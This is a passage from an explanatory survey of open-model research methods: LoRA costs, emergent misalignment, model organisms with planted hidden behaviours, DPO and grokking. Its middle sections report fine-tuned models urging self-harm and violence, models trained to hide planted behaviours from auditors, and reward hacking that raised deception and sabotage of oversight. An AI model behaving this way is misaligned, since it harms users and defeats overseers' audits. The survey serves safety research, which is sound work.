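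Some harmful behaviours are hard to study in ordinary models because they are rare or hidden. Methods for finding hidden behaviour also need test cases with a known answer. If a tool finds no secret loyalty in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the tool missed it or there was nothing to find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) adds that other influences are hard to control when misalignment arises by itself. If researchers plant the behaviour themselves, they can train a second copy of the model on matching harmless data and compare the two.

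### Fine-tuning on a single GPU

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and needs far more memory than running the model. For each weight, a typical training program stores the weight itself (2 bytes), its gradient (2), a more precise copy of the weight (4) and the optimizer's two running averages (8). That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suggested freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices beside each large one. If $W_0$ is a frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, its output for an input $x$ becomes:

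$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rank $r$ is a small number that the researcher chooses. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves normally at the start of training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the number of trained values is:

$$4096 \times 16 + 16 \times 4096 = 131{,}072$$

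The full matrix has 16.8 million numbers, 128 times as many as LoRA trains for it at rank 16. Applying LoRA at that rank to all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B means training about 42 million numbers. QLoRA, a 2023 variant by Tim Dettmers and colleagues, also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each.

| Method | Frozen weights | Trained numbers and their bookkeeping | Total for an 8-billion-parameter model |
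|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | About 17 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 4 GB | 0.7 GB | About 5 GB |

These estimates exclude activations, which add several gigabytes, or more with long texts. Even so, full fine-tuning needs at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs, while QLoRA fits on a gaming graphics card. Hu and colleagues reported a proportionally smaller saving for GPT-3, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Their full fine-tuning took only about 7 bytes per weight, so they presumably stored some numbers at lower precision.

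In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a LoRA run that makes a model misaligned takes 20 to 75 minutes on one recent data-centre GPU. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, each run costs between $1 and $4. Generating and grading the model's answers afterwards may well cost more than the training.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known discovery from this kind of fine-tuning was accidental. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. No example mentioned the flaws or stated a harmful intent (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*). The model still began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*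 (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity.

They also trained models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code with an educational purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) recounts that neither dataset had the effect. The educational control is more informative because its code was also insecure. Its result suggests that the model responds to the intent the data implies as well as to the code.

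The usual test has eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers picked these eight questions because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct reached 4.7% on the usual test, and Drake and Eberstadt got 6.6% when they repeated the recipe.

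The effect was weaker in the open model, but outsiders could look inside it. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues built organisms better suited to this. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports, and reproduced the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A single LoRA adapter of rank 1 was enough. At that rank, $B$ is one column $b$ and $A$ is one row $a$, so the adapter's contribution, leaving out the constant, is:

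$$BAx = (a \cdot x)\,b$$

The adapter can only add a multiple of the same vector $b$, whatever the prompt, so a researcher has very little to search through.

Soligo and colleagues also averaged activations to find a direction associated with misalignment. Adding this direction to a model's activations could induce misalignment, and removing it could reduce misalignment. Directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

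| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Train on insecure code and count misaligned answers | A fine-tuning API |
| Find out when in training the misalignment starts | Weights, or a service that saves checkpoints |
| Compare LoRA with full fine-tuning | Weights |
| Find a direction and add or remove it | Weights |
| Move a direction from one model to another | Weights of both models |

### Why narrow training has broad effects

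OpenAI's researchers could inspect GPT-4o's activations, which outsiders could do only with open models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on those activations. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, tested 1,000 of them by adding each to the activations, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest seemed to represent a toxic character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

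Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature raised a normal model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%. They then searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that matched the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

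In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think the persona account is mistaken. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each test prompt were from its average activations for the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning partly predict which prompts will get misaligned answers.

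Li and colleagues also found that the same content had about half the effect, on average, when they presented it as code instead of advice. The shared direction did not generalise across formats. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of about zero, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

The two accounts may be less opposed than Li and colleagues suggest, since similarity to the training data could determine which prompts bring out the persona. Their best evidence against this is that models prompted to act as an evil character showed no such pattern with distance from the training data. But a character assigned in a prompt may work differently from one strengthened by training.

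The training method also affects the results, which is a problem for groups that can afford only LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA took one GPU and produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning took eight H100s and produced 0.3%. In a separate comparison of LoRA ranks, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing persona that happens to write such code. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, so whether a LoRA result holds for full fine-tuning depends on the data.

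### How well the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned from insecure code both times. Three others did so once. The two consistent models each have more than 200 billion parameters, so Schreiber and Goldstein suspect that size matters.

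This seems to conflict with the results from Turner and colleagues' tiny model organisms, but those were fine-tuned on bad advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. That is partly unsurprising, because their test included questions about people's safety, a topic close to the advice.

They also saved a checkpoint every five steps. On average, models that became misaligned from insecure code had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping training early often avoided it. With medical advice, no model could learn at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned on the main test.

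Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight open models and 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the rate from its original value $r$ towards 100%:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r}{1 - r}$$

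The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models changed least. This could mean newer models are more robust, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the LoRA adapters reached the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may come from reduced capability. Each combination had only one training run.

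Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions, even though the same models had become noticeably more discriminatory.

Claims about repairing misaligned models need similar care. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments depended largely on the lengths of the training answers. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that common fixes can leave a model that passes the standard questions but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the training data, for instance by including a code template.

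### Hosted training and ready-made organisms

The largest open models are too big for one rented GPU even with LoRA. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its frozen weights alone would fill nearly 17 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Hosted training services solve this by keeping the model on their own hardware. Tinker, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models and charges by the token, at a rate that depends on the model. The researcher supplies the data, controls the training steps and can download the finished adapter. Providers of closed models reveal much less about their fine-tuning, and Miller and colleagues think this limits the scientific value of most work that relies on it. Researchers still need hardware that can run a very large model to study its internals, so hosted services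 are most useful for studying behaviour.

A group can also skip the training and download organisms that others have made. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B. They planted each behaviour with a rank-64 LoRA adapter in two ways:

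- For one version, they trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour.
- For the other, they trained on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it.

They then trained the models not to confess, again by two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

In one comparison of auditing tools, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each fine-tuned model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has the target model continue varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools. Average success across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of fine-tuned model to 22.2% for the hardest, so a tool tested on only one kind could look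 much better or worse than it is.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A behaviour that a researcher adds in an hour of narrow training may look quite different inside a model from one that arises over months of ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is a problem by comparing 33 model organisms with the original models on the first five tokens of random web text. Even on this unrelated text, the activation differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, for example, the differences pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments". An AI agent given this information was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training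 data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes also made the planted behaviour harder to instil.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 1-billion-parameter models. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for OLMo 2's original preference tuning and repeated that stage. Because a stronger quirk would be easier to find, they adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often across methods. The more realistic organisms were often harder for interpretability tools to read, and organisms trained to imitate another organism's answers were usually harder still. This is good evidence that earlier tests overstated how well the tools work, although even the realistic quirks were deliberate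 and the models were very small.

Narrow training can also make tools look worse than they are, because it damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many published organisms had become worse at ordinary conversation or reasoned in ways that gave them away. They also tested the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to activations partway through a model to show which words those activations make more likely. It revealed the planted behaviour more easily in organisms that had kept more of the original model's general ability.

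They recommend checking an organism's general knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations against the original model, as well as whether it shows the behaviour. Training with DPO caused less damage than training on example answers. So did moving the finished weights partway back towards the original:

$$W = (1-q)W_0 + qW_{\text{trained}}$$

With LoRA, scaling down the fine-tuning update only requires multiplying $\alpha$ by $q$, a number between 0 and 1, so a small group can try several values of $q$ without retraining.

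The objection has less force against research on emergent misalignment, which studies what narrow training does to a model. How often ordinary training would have the same effect is still uncertain. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not make the model broadly misaligned.

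## Tuning models on preferences with open tools

The model organisms described above mostly learned from example answers. Chat models also learn from comparisons between answers. Until 2023, this required a complicated procedure that few groups outside large companies could run well. That year, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which is not much harder to run than ordinary fine-tuning.

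### Reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

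OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that somebody prefers the answer $y_w$ to the answer $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it.

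In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept GPT-3 close to its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

This stage keeps four models in memory: the language model, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a value model that predicts scores, which PPO uses to calculate whether an answer did better than expected. If each had 8 billion parameters, the two in training would take 128 gigabytes each and the two frozen ones 16 each, for a total of 288 gigabytes before activations. The language model must also generate new answers throughout training, which is slow.

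The procedure is also fragile. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. Small details can also ruin a run, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives dropout as an example. Many training programs use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. PPO calculates each token's probability twice, and if dropout makes the two results differ too much, the algorithm may discard every update, so that the model learns nothing.

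Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. At the speed of Meta's GPUs in the OPT project, that is about 400 days on one GPU, which a well-equipped university could have managed. But academics did not have GPT-3's weights or a team of contractors, and few had the experience to get the four-model loop working. Public attempts could turn out badly. The Stanford researchers tested a publicly released model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's preference data, and found no prompt or sampling temperature with which it beat an untuned Pythia 2.8B.

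### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as reinforcement learning. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same probability for the frozen starting model, known as the reference model. For each prompt, the goal is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

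The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which earlier researchers had already found:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

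The best model, $\pi^*$, has the reference probabilities multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. One can check this by solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The solution looks useless in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ answers of just ten tokens. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

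$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability that depends only on the language model and the reference. DPO trains the language model, now written $\pi_\theta$, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If $\rho(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ is the log-ratio for an answer, the loss to minimise, averaged over all pairs, is:

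$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to give the preferred answer, and 0.37 times as likely to give the other. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, the preference probability is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

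Each pair affects the training in proportion to one minus this probability, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count most. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting and simply raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of the others, the model produced summaries consisting mostly of the word "when".

DPO needs no reward model, no value model and no new answers during training. The reference model never changes, so a program can calculate its probabilities once and then remove it from memory. Only the model being trained remains, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 gigabytes instead of 288, or far less with LoRA. The loss takes about six lines of PyTorch.

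### What the Stanford researchers tested

All the models trained in the DPO experiments were open. In the simplest experiment, GPT-2 large continued film reviews, and the preferences came from an existing program that rates how positive a text is. For any given distance from the reference model, DPO achieved a higher rating than PPO, even when PPO could use the program's ratings directly as its reward.

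They also trained GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons that OpenAI had published from the summarisation project Cotra wrote about. They used GPT-4 as a judge through the API, and it chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

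For dialogue, they trained Pythia 2.8B on 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers to be at least as good as those obtained by generating 128 answers and using a reward model to choose the best, a method far too slow for normal use.

Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments by asking people to compare summaries. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's choices matched theirs on 67% to 70% of these pairs, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with each other on 65%. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable stand-in for human judges, though with simple instructions it favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did. The comparison with PPO is weaker for dialogue because the team had no well-trained PPO model for that task. The models they tested had at most about 6 billion parameters.

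### Libraries, datasets and recipes

TRL, Hugging Face's free library for training language models after pretraining, is older than DPO and now includes it. A researcher supplies a model and a table of prompts with preferred and rejected answers, and the library trains the model, on one GPU if the model is small enough. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the library implements more than 75 training methods and is downloaded 3 million times a month. Other popular tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, are built on it.

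Zephyr, a chat model from Hugging Face, showed in October 2023 how much a small team could do with DPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. Without that step, DPO taught the model almost nothing. For the preferences, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models and GPT-4's scores for those answers. They took the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and one of the other three at random as rejected.

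Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, which would cost about $100 to $200 at $3 per GPU-hour. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 6.86. Meta had trained the larger model with reinforcement learning on a great deal of human feedback. Zephyr was much weaker than closed models at mathematics and programming, and much of its quality came from the OpenAI models that had written and graded its training data.

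With its Tülu models, Ai2 turned preference tuning into a documented recipe. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models on example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. They released the data, code and model from each stage. The DPO stage took 10 hours on eight H100s for the 8-billion-parameter model (about $240 at the same price) and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model (about $3,650).

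Others can now rerun these stages with their own changes. *WildTrace* (2026) repeats the DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on eight GPUs to study whether outsiders can detect what a model was trained on. But published recipes can still have gaps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reuses Ai2's scripts for OLMo 2, notes that the names of Ai2's reinforcement learning runs give learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while the published commands use 5 × 10⁻⁷. The logs that would show which rates were used are not public.

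### Variants

Because the loss is so short, a researcher can change one term and test the result within a day. Many did, often at universities:

| Method | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | Does not assume that preferences come from a score for each answer |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs |
| CPO | Combines training on good answers and on preferences in one stage |
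| ORPO | Drops the reference model and uses a penalty based on odds |
| R-DPO | Adds a penalty for length |
| SimPO | Drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token |

SimPO's loss shows how small the changes can be. Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

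Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that comparisons of DPO's variants had mostly found similar performance. When Lambert and colleagues tested SimPO, it lowered the model's average score from 55.7 to 52.9 at best. They tried only two settings, so this is weak evidence of how good SimPO can be. A version of DPO that divides by length scored from 46.8 to 57.3 across six settings. With differences this large between settings, researchers who tune their own method more carefully than its rivals can easily show an improvement.

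### Known failures

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the worked example they were +2 and −1, but −4 and −7 would give the same loss, even though the model would have become about 55 times less likely to give the preferred answer. The probability of preferred answers does often fall during DPO training, and the loss does not control which other answers become more likely. In safety training, if both answers in a pair are refusals, making both less likely could make the model more likely to comply.

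DPO tends to make answers longer. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer has more terms that can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answers in the data are usually longer, the model can learn to write longer answers rather than better ones, and a judge like GPT-4 may score them higher for their length. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, as SimPO does, reduces the problem.

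The model also copies whatever tastes the data contain. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO on 14 public preference datasets and tested each result. The table shows some of them:

| Preference data | Source of the preferences | Safety score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 93.1 | 58.1 |
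| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, scoring separate qualities | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteer users | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Volunteer users | 58.1 | 51.5 |

Ivison and colleagues infer that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Whatever the reason, a group that trains on this data without testing for safety could accidentally release a much less safe model. A smaller drop in safety can occur even with carefully chosen data. In the largest Tülu 3 model, DPO raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 30.4% to 49.8% but lowered the average safety score from 87.7 to 85.5.

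### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum, but the proof assumes a model that can represent any set of probabilities, and real training has a limited number of preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, a reward model can score new answers that the language model generates during training, while DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset.

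Ivison and colleagues trained models with PPO and DPO on the same five datasets, and the PPO models scored 0.7 points higher on average. They were better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (2.5). Much of the safety advantage came from the Chatbot Arena data, which reduced safety less with PPO than with DPO. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method, since the average scores of the DPO models in the table differ by up to 9.5 points.

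Lambert and colleagues found that PPO did about as well as DPO or slightly worse, but they did not tune the reward model. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. The Stanford paper's claim that DPO matches or beats PPO seems too strong in general, but for a group with one machine, a gain of less than a point from PPO is rarely worth 14 times the computing.

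### Whether DPO needed open weights

The derivation needed no model. It combines a 1952 formula for paired comparisons with a known solution to the reward problem, and anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic could have put the two together. Others were also looking for alternatives to the usual reinforcement learning. A few months earlier, *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) had proposed relabelling the instructions given to a model. Open weights also did not lead quickly to the idea, as GPT-2 large had been public since 2019 and GPT-J since 2021.

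Testing DPO meant training a model to minimise the DPO loss, which requires gradients. An API that returns token probabilities would only let a researcher calculate the loss. OpenAI's API later offered DPO, but a provider can only offer a method that already exists. Without open models, the Stanford group would have had to train its own, which was feasible at the size of GPT-2 but hardly at the size of GPT-J. The group also relied on preference data that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to publish.

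Open weights probably mattered most for the method's acceptance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) was an oral presentation at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2023. By then Zephyr had shown that the method worked on a stronger model, and anyone who doubted the result could repeat the training for a couple of hundred dollars. Ivison and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity in the open-source community to how easy it is to implement and use. The company Mistral used it for one of its chat models.

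If a company had invented DPO and used it privately, academics might not have heard of it for years. A university group probably could not have persuaded the field with experiments on GPT-2 alone.

### DPO beside GRPO in 2026

Reinforcement learning has since returned in a cheaper form. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), published in 2024, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another, so it needs no value model. If answer $j$ gets reward $r_j$, its advantage is:

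$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

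A program can check the answers to such questions, so there is no need for a reward model either. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 no longer needed one for that stage after switching to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. GRPO is slower than DPO because the model still has to write many answers during training, but the model can discover solutions that are not in any dataset. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), DPO gives up this exploration in exchange for simplicity and stability.

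DPO is still widely used, but now usually as one stage among several, as in the Olmo 3 recipe of Ettinger and colleagues. TRL's page on the Python package site PyPI lists supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO as its main methods. Hugging Face promises to keep TRL's DPO trainer stable, while ORPO is still experimental. GRPO suits tasks whose answers a program can check. A small group would usually still start with DPO for qualities such as tact or honesty about uncertainty, which people can judge by comparing two answers but no one can write a program to check.

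### Safety research or product improvement

Ouyang and colleagues present InstructGPT as alignment research. They argue that improving current models shows which methods work, and that several proposals for controlling superhuman systems use human feedback as a building block. In their view, companies that fine-tune on human data usually want better results for one use, whereas alignment researchers look for methods that work for general-purpose models. They acknowledge that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

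Their results also support the view that this was product development. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Getting better results from a much smaller model is a large commercial gain. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, even when a request could be harmful. The resulting model produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more when told to be toxic.

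The later papers vary in how much they address safety. Rafailov and colleagues mention safety as a motivation, but for dialogue they asked GPT-4 only which answer was more helpful. Tunstall and colleagues state that they did not consider whether Zephyr produces harmful outputs or gives illegal advice. Ivison and colleagues measured safety as one of six categories, and their Chatbot Arena result is a safety finding, though their paper is mostly about performance.

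Zephyr does not count as a safety experiment if such experiments have to measure something relevant to harm, and neither would much of the work on DPO variants. Any count of alignment-training papers depends heavily on whether it includes such work. But safety researchers have used DPO in work that clearly qualifies, such as building model organisms, and Goodfire's study of harmful compliance in Olmo 3 depended on public preference data.

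## Training small transformers from scratch

Some experiments don't need a released model. The researcher chooses a task, writes a short program to generate the data, and trains a tiny network on one GPU or a laptop. Unlike with Llama or GPT-2, she then knows the right output for every input, and sometimes also what the activations should represent.

### Grokking on modular addition

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

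The network has one layer with four attention heads, a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP with 512 neurons. It has about 226,000 weights, about 1/550 as many as GPT-2 small. It receives three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the last one.

The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers at OpenAI had discovered this delayed jump and named it grokking. Nanda and colleagues studied it because large models sometimes gain abilities suddenly too, and a harmful behaviour might appear in the same way. They wanted a measurement that changes gradually before the jump.

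Training a small transformer costs very little. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a replication with 400 public checkpoints, reports that the full 40,000 epochs take about 21 minutes on a small data-centre GPU or three hours on an ordinary processor. Even at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, the GPU run would cost about a dollar. In another replication, *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, 25,000 epochs took about two minutes.

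### The algorithm in the weights

A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was too large. The network uses trigonometry instead. It represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For some whole number $k$, let $\alpha = 2\pi ka/113$ be the angle for $a$, and let $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be the matching angles for $b$ and for a possible answer $c$. The calculation has four steps:

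1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, and $b$ into $\cos\beta$ and $\sin\beta$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, the output matrices compute a score that reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right:

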